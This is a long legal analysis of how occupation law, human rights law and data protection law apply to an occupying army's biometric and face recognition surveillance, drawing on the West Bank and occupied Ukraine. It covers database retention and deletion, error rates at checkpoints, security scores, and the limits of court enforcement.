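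A 1983 ruling by West Germany's Constitutional Court did much to shape data protection. The court struck down parts of a census law that let officials use people's answers to correct local registers. It held that people may in principle decide when, and within what limits, others learn about their private lives. Geiß and Lahmann, who quote that principle, see modern data protection laws as a detailed, legislated form of the human right to privacy.

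Lubin (2020), in *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection Under International Humanitarian Law*, identifies six emerging principles of data protection. Applied to an occupier's database, they would mean roughly the following:

| Principle | What it would mean for the database |
|---|---|
| Lawful, fair and transparent processing | The army publishes its rules and tells people when it enrols them. |
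| Accuracy | The army corrects mistaken identities and outdated security ratings. |
| Purpose and storage limitation | Soldiers do not search identity-card photographs for unrelated purposes, and they delete records they no longer need. |
| Individual participation | A resident can see her file, object to it and have errors corrected or erased. |
| Integrity and confidentiality | The army encrypts the records and limits who can open them. |
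| Accountability | An independent body inspects the database and can impose penalties. |

An army could follow some of these principles with little military disadvantage. For example, encrypting a handheld scanner doesn't help the enemy. Individual participation, which lets people ask what data is held about them, is harder because a bomber could ask whether the army has a file on him. Zwanenburg accepts that an army need not tell an enemy fighter that it is collecting his biometrics to decide whether to target him. But he generally expects the army to tell people what it collects and why, for example on a sign beside the camera.

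That exception does not explain failures in ordinary administration. COGAT's permit app gave Palestinians no way to ask for their data to be deleted, according to Shehabi's chapter in the book edited by Buchan and Lubin, and it is unclear what happened to the information the app had gathered under its earlier, much broader terms.

### Does local law bind the occupying army?

Article 43 of the Hague Regulations requires an occupier to respect the laws in force in the territory "unless absolutely prevented". Lawyers usually read this exception less strictly, as requiring only a real necessity. How much the duty protects residents' data depends first on what the local law contains.

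Ukraine's Law on Personal Data Protection took effect in January 2011, three years before Russia seized Crimea. By the time of the full-scale invasion in 2022, Article 7 prohibited the processing of biometric data and data on political opinions, subject to exceptions. One covers counter-terrorism and counter-intelligence work by state bodies acting within their legal powers.

The West Bank had no data protection law when Israel captured it in June 1967. No such statute existed anywhere until the German state of Hesse passed one in 1970. The Palestinian Basic Law, a provisional constitution, later made violating the sanctity of private life a crime, but the Palestinian Authority still had no general data protection statute in the early 2020s. It also has no jurisdiction over Israeli soldiers under the Oslo Accords. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 43 of the Hague Regulations protects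 laws that a local government passes after an occupation begins.

Even a good local data protection statute may not bind the occupying army. Grote writes on EJIL: Talk! that an occupying power would not be subject to the domestic law of the territory it occupies. Older US authorities support this view. In *Coleman v Tennessee* (1878), the US Supreme Court held that Union soldiers in enemy territory during the American Civil War had not been answerable to the local courts, and the US Army's 1956 manual exempts occupying troops from local law. The exemption has a practical purpose, which is to prevent local courts from, for example, trying soldiers for carrying rifles.

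An occupier still has a duty to respect local law when it governs, even though its soldiers are immune from local courts. Article 43 attaches this duty to the measures an occupier takes to restore public order and civil life. The duty covers a population registry or a permit database, because the army is doing work that local officials would otherwise do under local law, but it probably doesn't cover an army's own list of enemy fighters.

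Red Wolf is harder to classify because it both searches for suspects and controls who may enter a neighbourhood. When a search result determines whether a resident can get to work, the army is governing her, so the better view is that Article 43 applies. The occupier may still change the local law if Article 64 of the Fourth Geneva Convention allows it, but it must do so openly rather than ignore the statute.

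An occupier might also try to use the security exceptions in local law. Russia could argue that it has taken over the functions of the Ukrainian agencies that may process biometric data to fight terrorism. But Ukraine's parliament gave that power to Ukrainian state bodies, and a foreign army does not become a Ukrainian state body by taking over its functions. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on humanitarian law, warns against false comparisons between an occupier's rights and a sovereign's.

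Local institutions remain bound by data protection law whether or not the army is. Geiß and Lahmann point out that a war does not release banks, hospitals or public offices from data protection duties that already apply to them. A clinic in an occupied Ukrainian town must therefore still protect its patients' files, although the law is of little practical help to its director if armed soldiers want those files.

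### Does the occupier's own law follow its army?

Israel's Protection of Privacy Law of 1981 regulates databases as well as intrusions into private life. Israeli statutes do not automatically apply to Palestinians in the West Bank, where the military commander legislates by order. But the law arguably covers a database kept in Israel, wherever the people recorded in it live. It could therefore cover the photographs the army reportedly uploaded to a data centre near Tel Aviv.

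The statute's security exceptions would then remove most of the protection. Section 19 exempts certain security authorities, including the police, the internal security service and the army's intelligence branch, from liability for infringements they reasonably commit in the course of their duties. People also have no right to inspect those authorities' databases. Section 19 does not name COGAT, so a Palestinian might have a better claim over misused permit data, although COGAT could argue that the law authorised its actions. HaMoked's petition about the permit app relied partly on the right to privacy in Israeli law, but the judges dismissed it without settling the point.

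Israel applies its own statutes in East Jerusalem, so a resident there does not face the same territorial obstacle in an Israeli court, but the exemption for the police still applies. Shehabi reports that in 2011 the police were running the Old City's Mabat 2000 system without a code of practice on its permitted uses or on how long to keep footage. By 2022 the system had about 400 cameras covering roughly 90 per cent of the Old City's public areas, and he could not tell whether the police had adopted a code.

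In the rest of the West Bank, any rules would most likely be in military orders. The 1969 order on identity cards and the population registry gives the army a basis for recording residents' details, but it predates automated face searches by decades. When the army commented on Blue Wolf to the Washington Post in 2021, it did not cite an order on who may search the database or when soldiers must delete facial data, although unpublished instructions may exist.

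Lubin considers Israel's biometrics law unjustifiably discriminatory because it does not protect Palestinians in the occupied territory. Shehabi replies that applying Israeli law there as Israeli law would amount to annexation, and that copying it into a military order would exceed the commander's powers. This is a strong objection to importing a whole statute, but a much weaker one to an order that restricts only soldiers. For example, an order to delete images of faces that produce no match after two weeks would take no power from the displaced government and impose nothing on residents. As a least-bad option, Shehabi suggests that an occupier could use its handling of settlers' data as a reference for its duties to protected persons, at least in ordinary administration.

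American law gives even less protection to people whose biometrics US forces collected abroad. The Privacy Act of 1974 protects only US citizens and permanent residents, so an Iraqi cannot use it to see or correct an iris record in a Pentagon database. Russia's 2006 law on personal data covers foreigners and normally requires written consent for biometric processing. But it waives consent where legislation on defence, security, counter-terrorism or border crossings provides for the processing, and these exceptions cover most of Russia's biometric processing in occupied Ukraine.

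### What European law leaves out

The GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, such as those concerning national security, or to member states' activities under the EU's common foreign and security policy. Geiß and Lahmann conclude that, because of these exclusions, the GDPR does not seem to apply to state conduct in armed conflict. The GDPR also does not apply in northern Cyprus. Legally, the territory joined the EU with the rest of the island in 2004, but the accession treaty suspended EU law in areas outside the Cypriot government's control.

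The GDPR's definition of biometric data would matter to any army that adopted its rules. Zwanenburg cites the legal scholar Els Kindt, who reads the definition as excluding face photographs that an organisation only stores. On this reading, a photograph is personal data from the start but becomes biometric data only when software processes it for comparison. An army could therefore store millions of identity-card pictures under the ordinary rules, and the stricter rules for sensitive data would apply once it turned them into biometric templates. An army that wanted to avoid misuse would need limits on the archive too, because the conversion takes very little effort.

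The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, a military system falls under the Act if someone also uses it for law enforcement or public security. An occupying army does a great deal of policing, so an EU state that became an occupier could not avoid the Act simply by calling its face search system military. But no court has decided whether the Act would apply to policing outside the EU.

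Some European states have gone beyond what EU law requires. Zwanenburg gives the example of the Netherlands, which has applied parts of the GDPR to military operations. The Dutch implementing act extends the regulation's rules to the armed forces but lets the defence minister exempt a deployment from them, provided the minister tells the data protection authority as soon as possible. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 also covers the armed forces, with exemptions from many of its rules where national security or defence requires them.

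The Dutch rules have had some effect at home. In November 2020 the defence minister stopped a new army centre from gathering information about Dutch society during the pandemic, after the newspaper NRC revealed that the centre had been doing so without a proper legal basis. This suggests that soldiers can work under data protection law. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so during an occupation, because the minister could have suspended the rules for a mission abroad.

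### Convention 108 and its replacement

The Council of Europe's Convention 108, opened for signature in 1981, was the first treaty on data protection. States outside Europe can join, but Israel and the United States have not. The treaty requires parties to collect data for specified purposes, keep them accurate and secure, and let people see and correct their records. Article 9 allows exceptions that are provided for by law and necessary in a democratic society for aims such as state security and public safety. States may also exclude whole categories of files.

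European data protection rules do not apply directly to the occupation of Palestine, but they may apply directly to the occupation of Ukraine. Ukraine has been a party to Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, since 2011 and Russia since 2013, and the treaty stayed open to Russia after the Council expelled it in 2022. In *Biometric Surveillance and the Law of Occupation*, a master's thesis at Lund University, Lillieroth Charalambous (2026) uses the European rules only as an analogy because she thinks they do not apply directly to either occupation.

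The 1981 text of Convention 108 protects everyone "in the territory of each Party". Russia would struggle to argue that Melitopol is foreign territory, since it claims to have annexed the region. It has a better defence in the declaration it made when it joined, which excludes personal data that are state secrets under Russian law. That exclusion could easily cover a filtration database.

The modernised version, Convention 108+, would be much more useful in occupied territory. It no longer refers to territory and applies to data processing within a state's jurisdiction. This matches the way human rights courts treat occupation. Grote notes on EJIL: Talk! that it also does not allow a blanket exemption for military activities. States may limit several of its rules for national security and defence, but processing for those purposes must still have independent and effective supervision. Convention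 108+ had not entered into force when she wrote in November 2025.

### The Red Cross's rules for itself

The ICRC needs people's data for some of the same reasons as an occupier, including tracing the missing and distributing aid. It adopted general data protection rules in 2015 and a separate biometrics policy in 2019. The policy rules out a central biometric database for aid distribution. The ICRC prefers to store each person's biometric template on a card that the person keeps.

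*Data Protection as an International Legal Obligation for International Organizations* (Lubin, 2022) reports that these rules bind only the ICRC, which regards them as voluntary best practice. They did not prevent a breach in November 2021, when hackers exploited an unpatched vulnerability and accessed the records of more than 515,000 people, including missing people, their families and detainees. The breach is mainly evidence for collecting less data, because hackers can't steal a biometric template from a database if it is stored only on a person's card. An occupier could also cite it as evidence that even careful organisations lose data.

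An occupier could copy the card system, and the ICRC's policy is a good model for permits and aid. It is a poor model for intelligence, because the main military reason for having a central database is to find an unknown attacker in a crowd, and the card system cannot do that.

### Do the principles bind an occupier?

The six principles would bind every occupier directly if they were customary law. Lubin acknowledges that their status as custom is highly controversial, because states still disagree about basic questions of privacy and data protection. He also points out that aid organisations weaken the case for custom when they adopt rules without saying that the law requires them to. He wants these organisations to state that they are following a legal obligation.

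More than 140 countries have data protection laws, but most of these laws exempt at least some national security work. They are therefore much better evidence of what states require of banks and hospitals than of what states accept for their armies. Shehabi doubts that data protection principles are emerging as international norms outside Europe. He notes that even within Europe, Norway argued in *Big Brother Watch* that the European Court of Human Rights should not import concepts from EU data protection law.

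The principles have a firmer basis in the right to privacy. In its 1988 comment on Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the Human Rights Committee wrote that the law must regulate the holding of personal information in data banks. States must keep the information from people who have no legal right to it. Everyone should be able to find out what data the authorities store about them and why, and to request correction or deletion if the data are wrong or unlawfully held. Israel and the United States are parties to the Covenant, so this interpretation applies to them even without a data protection treaty, as long as they accept that the Covenant applies in occupied territory.

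Grote shows on *EJIL: Talk!* that the European Court of Human Rights has reached similar results under Article 8 of the European Convention. In *Khelili v Switzerland* (2011), the Geneva police recorded a woman as a prostitute, which she denied, and kept the label in their files for years. The court found that this violated Article 8. The same reasoning would apply to an unfounded security rating that soldiers see whenever they scan someone's face.

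The court took much the same approach to purpose limitation in *Surikov v Ukraine* (2017). A state-owned company had refused to promote an employee because of a mental health diagnosis that the military authorities had recorded when they found him unfit for service. The court again found a violation, partly because the law let employers obtain and use such data for purposes unrelated to the original collection.

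Grote argues that a data protection principle can also become part of an occupier's obligations under occupation law, when the occupier has to follow it to avoid harm that humanitarian law prohibits. For example, if an occupying army keeps a list of residents who reported looters, its duty to protect those residents from violence would include encrypting the list so that a local gang couldn't read it.

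Shehabi thinks purpose limitation fits occupation law especially badly. He suggests that it may come from the French administrative rule against misusing public power, which presumes that officials act in good faith and that other institutions check them, neither of which suits an occupier. He also reasons that if gathering intelligence is a legitimate security measure, any genuine military necessity would justify using the results.

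Occupation law has no general ban on reusing data. But issuing an identity card and searching its photograph are separate measures under Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, so the army still has to justify the search. This requirement is weaker than the GDPR's purpose limitation because a real security need could satisfy it, but it would still prevent an army from using the photographs it holds however it likes.

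Other parts of modern data protection law are still only good practice for most occupiers. No treaty in force clearly requires Israel or the United States to appoint a data protection officer for an occupied territory or to notify residents of every breach. Grote suggests that armies write their own data protection frameworks, adapted to armed conflict, as aid organisations have done. The main risk is that a minister could suspend such a framework for a deployment, as the Dutch act allows, so it may not apply when an occupation begins.

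## Do the rules still work when surveillance is automated and covers everyone?

Lawyers disagree about how much artificial intelligence changes. Zwanenburg concluded in 2026 that AI-supported biometric systems mostly raise the same legal issues as other biometric systems, but that AI amplifies those issues. AI gives armies a reason to collect more data, because developers need data to train the software, and it lets armies analyse far more of it. His one exception was that AI makes different mistakes from humans.

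The opposing argument is that the rules mostly apply to one act against one person, such as a soldier coercing a witness or an officer interning a suspect. When a machine scans everyone, each scan may be trivial and the harm may come from all the scans together. For example, Omar Yousef Shehabi writes in the book published by CCDCOE that surveillance has left Palestinian society "more atomised, more riven with suspicion" and less able to mobilise against Israeli rule.

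Increasing the scale of surveillance can make a lawful measure unlawful under a rule that weighs burdens against benefits, such as proportionality, but not under a rule that prohibits a type of act. For example, Article 31 of the Fourth Geneva Convention bans coercion, so a million scans carried out without coercion don't breach it.

### An invented checkpoint network

In a hypothetical example, an occupying army scans every face at a network of checkpoints. It makes 100,000 scans a day, 20 of them of wanted people. The system recognises 90 per cent of the wanted people, or 18 of the 20. It gives a false alarm on only 0.1 per cent of the other 99,980 scans, but that is still about 100 false alarms a day.

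| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not wanted | 100 | 99,880 | 99,980 |
| Total | 118 | 99,882 | 100,000 |

About 85 per cent of the alarms are wrong because wanted people are so rare that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces more false alarms than correct ones. If soldiers arrest the 18 wanted people correctly flagged, and only the other two wanted people return the next day, about 98 per cent of that day's alarms will be wrong.

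The commander still has a good defence, because an alarm raises the chance that a person is wanted from one in 5,000 to about one in seven. If soldiers instead stopped 118 people at random each day, they would find a wanted person about once every six weeks.

No rule of occupation law sets a maximum error rate, so false alarms alone do not make the network unlawful. What soldiers do after an alarm matters more. If they spend five minutes checking the person's identity card, 100 innocent people lose about eight hours a day in total. An army looking for bombers could probably justify that as a security measure under Article 27 of the Convention. If they hold the person overnight, the army detains 100 innocent people a day. Article 9 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary detention, and an officer who knows that five in six alarms are wrong could hardly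 treat an alarm alone as sufficient grounds. Shooting someone because of an alarm would be plainly unlawful, since Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

The scans themselves are harder to challenge. In its 1988 comment on privacy, the Human Rights Committee wrote that authorities must decide case by case whether to interfere with it. Bulk programmes are hard to reconcile with that requirement, according to ComplexDiscovery's summary of Scenario 35, the hypothetical occupation in the Cyber Law Toolkit. Nobody at the invented checkpoints decides anything about the 99,882 people who pass without an alarm. But the comment is not binding, and the European Court of Human Rights has since accepted bulk interception with strict safeguards.

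### When soldiers trust the machine

The calculation assumes that soldiers respond to an alarm by checking again, but automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much, makes them less likely to do so. The system's design can make the problem worse. According to Shehabi, Israel's Blue Wolf app uses a colour code to show a soldier whether to let someone pass, hold them for questioning or arrest them. A soldier who sees only the colour cannot tell how strong the match is.

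Soldiers who have stopped five innocent people for every wanted one may instead start waving everyone through. The army would then be scanning the whole population for almost no gain in security. A commander who has to show that a system is necessary should therefore test how soldiers respond to its alarms as well as how often the software is right.

A tired sentry may mistake a man for a bomber once, but a face recognition system may make the same mistake at every checkpoint, every day. If the errors in the example were random, someone who crossed twice a day on 250 days a year would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, many people would never have one and a few would have them constantly. An average error rate does not show this, so an army should also count how often it wrongly stops the same person.

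Error rates can change after testing. Zwanenburg describes "drift", in which the people or conditions a system is used on gradually diverge from its training data. According to Kajander and colleagues, he said at a 2025 conference in Tallinn that accuracy is often lower in practice than advertised. Error rates also depend on the threshold the operator sets for a match. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition with a threshold of 80 per cent, the software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with photographs of people who had been arrested. Amazon replied that it recommended a higher threshold for police work.

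The legal scholar Anna Greipl argues that biometric systems may misidentify people with disabilities, or fail to recognise them, because the systems rely on an idea of a normal, unchanging body (summarised in Zwanenburg, Kajander and colleagues, 2025, *Introduction to Symposium on the Law Applicable to the Use of Biometrics*). Greipl writes about combat, but a man with a scarred face could have the same problem at a checkpoint. Article 11 of the UN disability convention, which Israel and Russia have joined, requires states to protect disabled people during armed conflict, but it sets no standard for how accurate face scanners must be for them.

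### Harm that adds up

Even a system that never made a mistake would record where everyone went. Shehabi borrows the term "exclusionary surveillance" from the scholar Ariel Handel to describe the effect of surveillance in the West Bank. Checkpoints and permits divide the territory into small areas, and people leave a data trail when they move between them. This discourages them from moving.

Occupation law's closest rule on surveillance of a whole population is Article 43 of the Hague Regulations, which protects civil life. In human rights law, under *Rotaru*, a court can consider everything in one person's file together. The UN human rights office goes further than the individual file, and Zwanenburg quotes its concern that remote biometric surveillance may be disproportionate partly because of its "broad impact on large numbers of people".

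But cases usually start with a person who can show harm, and the harm to each person may be small. Judges dismissed HaMoked's petition against the Israeli permit app as theoretical. The petition named no individual petitioners and alleged no actual harm.

The ICJ's 2004 opinion on the separation wall offers a way around this. The judges considered the wall together with its "associated régime" of permits and other restrictions, and found that the combination gravely infringed Palestinians' rights. Shehabi regards surveillance technology as an integral part of that regime today. A court could likewise assess a city's cameras, checkpoints and databases together. But the effects of surveillance are harder to see than those of the wall, which had cut identifiable farmers off from their land. An occupier could look for these effects by comparing clinic attendance and family visits before and after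 it switched on the cameras.

### Inferences and security scores

An army can collect facts lawfully and infer something from them that it had no right to demand. Suppose a woman's crossing times show that she visits a cancer clinic every Tuesday. Nobody has forced her to reveal her illness, so Article 31's ban on coercion doesn't help her. Article 27 protects her honour, which the ICRC's experts took to include personal secrets. This protection could cover a correct inference about her illness. It is less clear that it covers a wrong inference, such as that she is meeting an insurgent, because a wrong inference doesn't reveal a secret.

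Software of this kind is already on sale. Shehabi describes a product from the Israeli company AnyVision, now called Oosto, that could follow a person across several cameras and store the face of everyone who passed. It also reportedly used machine learning to identify suspicious behaviour. Israeli and international media reported that Israel had used the company's technology throughout the West Bank, but AnyVision denied this.

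A security score combines many inferences about a person into one number. These scores can reinforce themselves. If a false alarm leads soldiers to stop a woman, the stop goes into her file, her score worsens, and they stop her more often. Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits treating her worse because of her politics or religion, but not because of a careless calculation. The data protection principle of accuracy is hard to apply to a prediction, because if the army rates someone as 30 per cent likely to attack and she never does, that does not prove the rating wrong.

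Geiß and Lahmann suggest considering special wartime protection for the categories of data that the GDPR treats as sensitive, including health, religion, political opinions and biometrics. To deal with security scores, the protection would also have to cover inferred data. The EU's Court of Justice took that approach in 2022, when it held that information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation counts as sensitive data. In 2023 it held that a German credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an army could not avoid responsibility for a score by pointing out that a soldier made the final decision. Neither judgment binds an occupying army, but both would be useful models.

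### Keeping and deleting data

The right to privacy comes closest to setting a time limit on keeping biometric data. Zwanenburg derives from it the rule that an army should not keep such data longer than its purpose requires. Machine learning makes that limit easier to extend, because better software can make old data useful again. A street photograph that was too blurred to identify anyone in 2015 may be searchable today, so an intelligence officer can nearly always give a reason to keep it.

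Few armies have fixed deadlines for deleting data, even at home. Uchenna Orji, a specialist in Nigerian cyber law, told the Tallinn conference that Nigeria's 2023 data protection statute largely exempts military and intelligence bodies. Nigerian law doesn't limit how long these bodies may keep data, or require a judge or independent reviewer to approve military access to biometric databases.

After an army deletes a photograph, it may still have the biometric template made from it and a security score that depended on it, and allied states may still hold copies. A useful rule would give each record an expiry date that also applied to everything derived from it, and would require partners to delete their copies. Officers could extend the date for a named suspect if they gave a written reason. The army would then have to justify keeping data, instead of residents having to find out what it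 holds.

### Reuse for attacks and for training

An army could reuse data from an identity card or permit application to decide whom to attack. The symposium introduction by Zwanenburg and colleagues describes Emelie Andersin's study of software that uses face recognition to suggest targets. Her example is Lavender, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. She warns that commanders may receive a target without being able to see how the software chose it. If the software treats an uncertain face match as a fact, the commander may never learn that the match was uncertain.

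Occupation law covers the collection of the photograph, and the law on attacks requires the commander to verify the target, but neither has a specific rule on moving the photograph from one system to the other. Under Article 27, the army should have to justify the new use separately, though a commander could argue that preventing an attack is an obvious security need. The main danger is that a permit database may not be accurate enough for targeting, because an error rate that may be tolerable for checking a card, such as five false alarms out of six, is too high for bombing a house.

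India has a stricter rule for its own population. Its identity programme, Aadhaar, holds data on about 1.3 billion people, and the law reserves it for civilian uses such as welfare. Speakers at the Tallinn conference, including an Indian naval officer, said that each military or intelligence use requires separate authorisation and must concern national security. An occupier could adopt a similar rule for its civil registry, although the rule's value would depend on who authorised each use.

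Armies can also use people's faces to train new models. Privacy International writes in *On the Applicable Legal Frameworks and Regulatory Gaps* that existing legal frameworks do not adequately address how developers of military systems obtain or manage training data. Military data is scarce, as Zwanenburg notes, so millions of faces from an occupied territory would be valuable to a developer. The right to privacy would require the developer to use no more personal data than necessary.

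Training on local faces could benefit residents, because it should reduce false matches among them. That is a good argument for improving the system they already have to use, but it does not justify using their faces to build a product for export or for police in the occupying state. Shehabi calls the Palestinian territory Israel's "proving grounds" for new technologies, but his examples mostly concern the reuse of technology and do not show that companies trained commercial models on Palestinians' data.

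### When the computers are elsewhere

An occupier can process data outside the territory where it was collected. In Scenario 35, State A sends the territory's internet traffic through servers in its own country. According to *The Legal Implications of AI-Enabled Surveillance and Military Operations in Palestine*, an article on MTLR's law-review blog, a $1.2 billion cloud contract signed in April 2021 has let Israel store and process surveillance data for military operations.

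The occupier keeps its duties under Article 27 when it moves the data abroad, because those duties depend on its power over the person, not on where the server is. But a local data protection authority can't inspect a server abroad. If the server is in a third country, other governments may be able to get the data. Jacqueline Van De Velde, another contributor to the CCDCOE book, gives the example of the American CLOUD Act, which lets some foreign governments request data directly from US companies without a warrant from an American judge.

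Van De Velde proposes using the law of neutrality, which governs states that stay out of a war. Under a 1907 Hague convention, a neutral state doesn't have to stop the warring parties from using its telegraph and telephone lines. If it restricts this use, it must treat both sides equally and ensure that private companies do the same. She suggests that neutral governments could review requests from warring states for data and digital services, and block or delay those that would favour one side. Neutrality law would apply without proof that the neutral state controlled any territory abroad, and governments could not suspend it in an emergency, as they can with some human rights.

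However, neutrality law protects the balance between armies, not the people they watch. A company that offered the same face search to both sides would treat them equally. Van De Velde also acknowledges that the number of companies and automated transfers may make her proposal impractical.

### If someone steals the database

Zwanenburg reports an example from Asaf Lubin in which an occupying power collects extensive personal data on civilians but neglects the most basic cybersecurity, and someone breaches the database. Lubin argues that the occupier has violated the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which he reads as covering data as well as physical harm.

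Article 27 also requires an occupier to protect residents from violence. The occupier should therefore secure a list of people who have helped its police, because a leak could get them killed. The duty is less useful when stolen data leads to fraud or embarrassment rather than violence. Zwanenburg finds a general duty to keep data secure in the right to privacy and data protection law, and arguably in humanitarian law.

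AI increases the risk in two ways. An attacker who interferes with a model's training may be able to insert a hidden way into the system, and can then use other AI tools to quickly find the most useful records in a stolen database. People can't change their fingerprints the way they can change a stolen password. An army can reduce the damage by encrypting the data, storing names separately from faces, and limiting how many records one user can open. These measures barely reduce its military advantage, so the army would find it hard to argue that necessity prevented them.

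### When the occupation ends

Neither the Hague Regulations nor the Fourth Geneva Convention requires a departing army to delete its biometric database. The United States kept its Iraqi records, and in Afghanistan the Taliban took over the ministries that ran the government's databases. Most of this data was collected outside any occupation, but an occupier that hands its data to a local government runs the same risk that the government will fall and its successor will take over the data.

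Occupation law may still apply to an army that withdraws but keeps using the data to govern, because the ICJ's 2024 test does not require it to stay in the territory at all times (Lieber Institute, *Of Evolving Belligerent Occupation Law*, 2026). Merely keeping a copy in a distant archive would not count as governing. In that case, human rights law might be the only protection, particularly if the state searched the archive on its own territory.

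Deleting everything would also create problems, because families may need the records of people who disappeared in custody and prosecutors may need biometric evidence of war crimes. The population registry may also belong to the territory's own government. Article 53 of the Convention prohibits an occupier from destroying public or private property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. According to Just Security, the ICRC considers data to be property under that article. On that view, an occupier that wiped the registry as it left could be violating the Convention.

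An occupier should therefore decide what will happen to each kind of record before it enrols anyone. It could return the civil registry, give records about missing people to the ICRC, preserve evidence for a court, and delete the face searches and security scores. What happened in Afghanistan is a reason to hand over as little sensitive data as possible, even to a friendly government. Local officials, for example, can pay pensions without the occupier's iris scans.

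### No review before deployment

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states, when they develop or acquire a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", to check whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. A face database used for permits and checkpoints is probably none of these. Zwanenburg concludes that biometric systems do not in principle require an Article 36 review unless they form part of a weapon or method of warfare. Shehabi similarly thinks that most surveillance technology in the Palestinian territory falls outside the article, with the possible exception of offensive cyber tools.

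An army might therefore have to review a drone that uses face recognition to attack one person, but not a checkpoint system that scans a whole city. Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, although the American military reviews new weapons under its own policy.

Human rights law may fill some of this gap, if Daragh Murray is right that it requires states to assess a system's effects in advance. In his view, states should examine how an AI tool will probably work while they are developing it, and look for mistaken assumptions. They should then assess it again before each deployment, for that place and purpose. This duty would cover far more than Article 36 does, but Murray infers it from general human rights principles, so a state could deny that it exists.

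A single assessment would soon be out of date. Some face recognition systems keep learning from the new people they process, and an army can change the matching threshold or connect another database in an afternoon. A checkpoint system that officers approved for verifying permits could become a search tool without new hardware. An occupier would have to repeat the assessment after each important change and check the system's results in use. Someone outside the unit that bought the system should do the assessment, because that unit has an interest in approving its own purchase.

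### Can the old rules adapt?

Defenders of the existing law can point out that its drafters often chose broad words so that it would last. The ICJ held in 1996 that the principles of the law of armed conflict apply to weapons of the past, present and future. Just Security's survey of the ICRC's 2025 Commentary describes several reasonable updates. For example, an army may use email to warn a hospital that the hospital is about to lose its protection, and the rules on medical vehicles can cover driverless ones.

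Scenario 35 is a more relevant example because its analysis relies on no rule written for data, yet concludes that State A probably violated humanitarian law. The law professor Eyal Benvenisti, whom Shehabi cites, says that human dignity arguably obliges an occupying army to treat residents "as ends and not merely as means". A lawyer could also use that principle against a programme that collected everyone's facial data only to train a product.

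Interpretation has limits, though. In Scenario 35, Grote assumes a leaked note and a programme that did not work, but real lawyers rarely have such evidence. Just Security's survey criticises the ICRC for concluding, with too little support from state practice, that data is property. Even if the ICRC is right, Article 53 prohibits destroying property, so it would not stop an army from copying facial data. The Commentary leaves open whether copying data could count as pillage under Article 33, because the owner still has the original.

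Broad rules also leave many decisions to commanders, who have strong reasons to collect more data. Leah West, writing for the Lieber Institute, recalls that during her deployment she never thought about the local population's privacy, and that her outlook was "give me as much information as you can get". That attitude is understandable in someone responsible for soldiers' lives, but it is also why a deletion deadline would probably restrain an army more than a general duty to respect the person. Grote warns on EJIL: Talk! that if an army relies only on humanitarian law, personal data will probably be less fully protected than it would be under data protection law.

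Lillieroth Charalambous writes that states have not updated the law of occupation by treaty since 1977, but she sees humanitarian law, human rights law and data protection law converging on biometric privacy. Geiß and Lahmann propose that lawyers start from data protection principles and work out how these should apply in war, instead of asking, as they usually do, whether data fits old terms such as "object" and "attack". The two scholars consider a complete ban on wartime surveillance and espionage inconceivable, but they suggest discussing bans on particular uses, such as publishing sensitive personal data or exploiting it for extortion.

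Some critics worry that detailed rules would make mass surveillance respectable. The Datasphere Initiative's *Data in war* raises the possibility that all-seeing surveillance of an occupied territory can never be responsible. Shehabi has a similar concern, based on Israel's permit system, where clearer criteria left the security services with nearly all their discretion.

The danger depends partly on how states write the rules. A licensing scheme would let an army enrol everyone if it completed the right forms, and the army could then cite its licence in court. A ban on using a face database to recruit informers would give it no such permission. Deletion deadlines are less clear-cut, because requiring an army to delete non-matches after two weeks implies that it may keep them until then. States could reduce that risk by stating in the rule that it creates no new power to collect data, so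 the army would still have to show why it needed to scan everyone.

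## Who can enforce the limits, and do they reach the companies involved?

A deletion deadline protects residents only if somebody can make the army keep to it. Suppose a woman in Hebron, whom nobody suspects of anything, wants the Israeli army to remove her face from the database that Red Wolf uses, and a woman in Melitopol wants Russia to delete the fingerprints and photographs that officers took when they screened her in August 2022. Both have a good case under the right to privacy, but finding a court that will hear them and that the occupier will obey is much harder.

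### The occupier's own courts

Palestinians have petitioned Israel's Supreme Court against the army since the early 1970s, when the government chose not to dispute the court's power to review the army's actions in occupied territory. The woman in Hebron would have to write to the army first and could petition if it refused. The judges could order the army to delete her record or publish rules on who may search the database. The army generally obeys such orders, though sometimes slowly. In 2007 the court rejected a section of the separation barrier at the village of Bil'in, and the army did not move it until 2011.

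Her petition would depend on the proportionality test in *Beit Sourik*, the 2004 case about another part of the barrier. The judges ask three questions:

1. Does the measure have a rational connection to its aim?
2. Could a less harmful measure achieve the aim equally well?
3. Is the harm in proportion to the benefit?

In *Beit Sourik* the army satisfied the judges on the first two questions but lost on the third, because its route cut more than 13,000 farmers off from their land.

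The army might well get past the first two questions again by arguing that a smaller database would miss attackers nobody had suspected. The woman's best argument would therefore be that keeping everyone else's facial data is disproportionate to the extra security it provides.

She would need evidence of how much security the army would lose. The villagers in *Beit Sourik* had the support of the Council for Peace and Security, a group of retired Israeli officers who proposed an alternative route and explained why it would be safe. Few former intelligence officers could do the same for secret software without breaking the law. The army could also show its evidence to the judges in private. The court normally asks the petitioner to agree to this. If she agrees, she can't see the evidence to challenge it, and if she refuses, the judges may presume that the army acted lawfully.

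Nobody appears to have petitioned the court against Red Wolf, Blue Wolf or any other face recognition system in the West Bank. The closest case is HaMoked's petition over the permit app, which failed in court but led COGAT to narrow the app's terms. The legal scholar David Kretzmer has described a wider pattern in which the court seldom rules against the army on major policies, but officials often concede something to avoid a judgment.

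In April 2020 the court restrained mass surveillance of Israelis when it held that the internal security service could not keep tracking coronavirus patients' phones unless parliament passed a law allowing it. A Palestinian petitioner could ask for an equally clear legal basis, though in the West Bank a military order might be enough.

The woman in Melitopol could sue in a Russian court, where she would have to rely on a data protection law with wide exceptions for security. She would also draw attention to herself in a town where people who oppose the occupation risk arrest.

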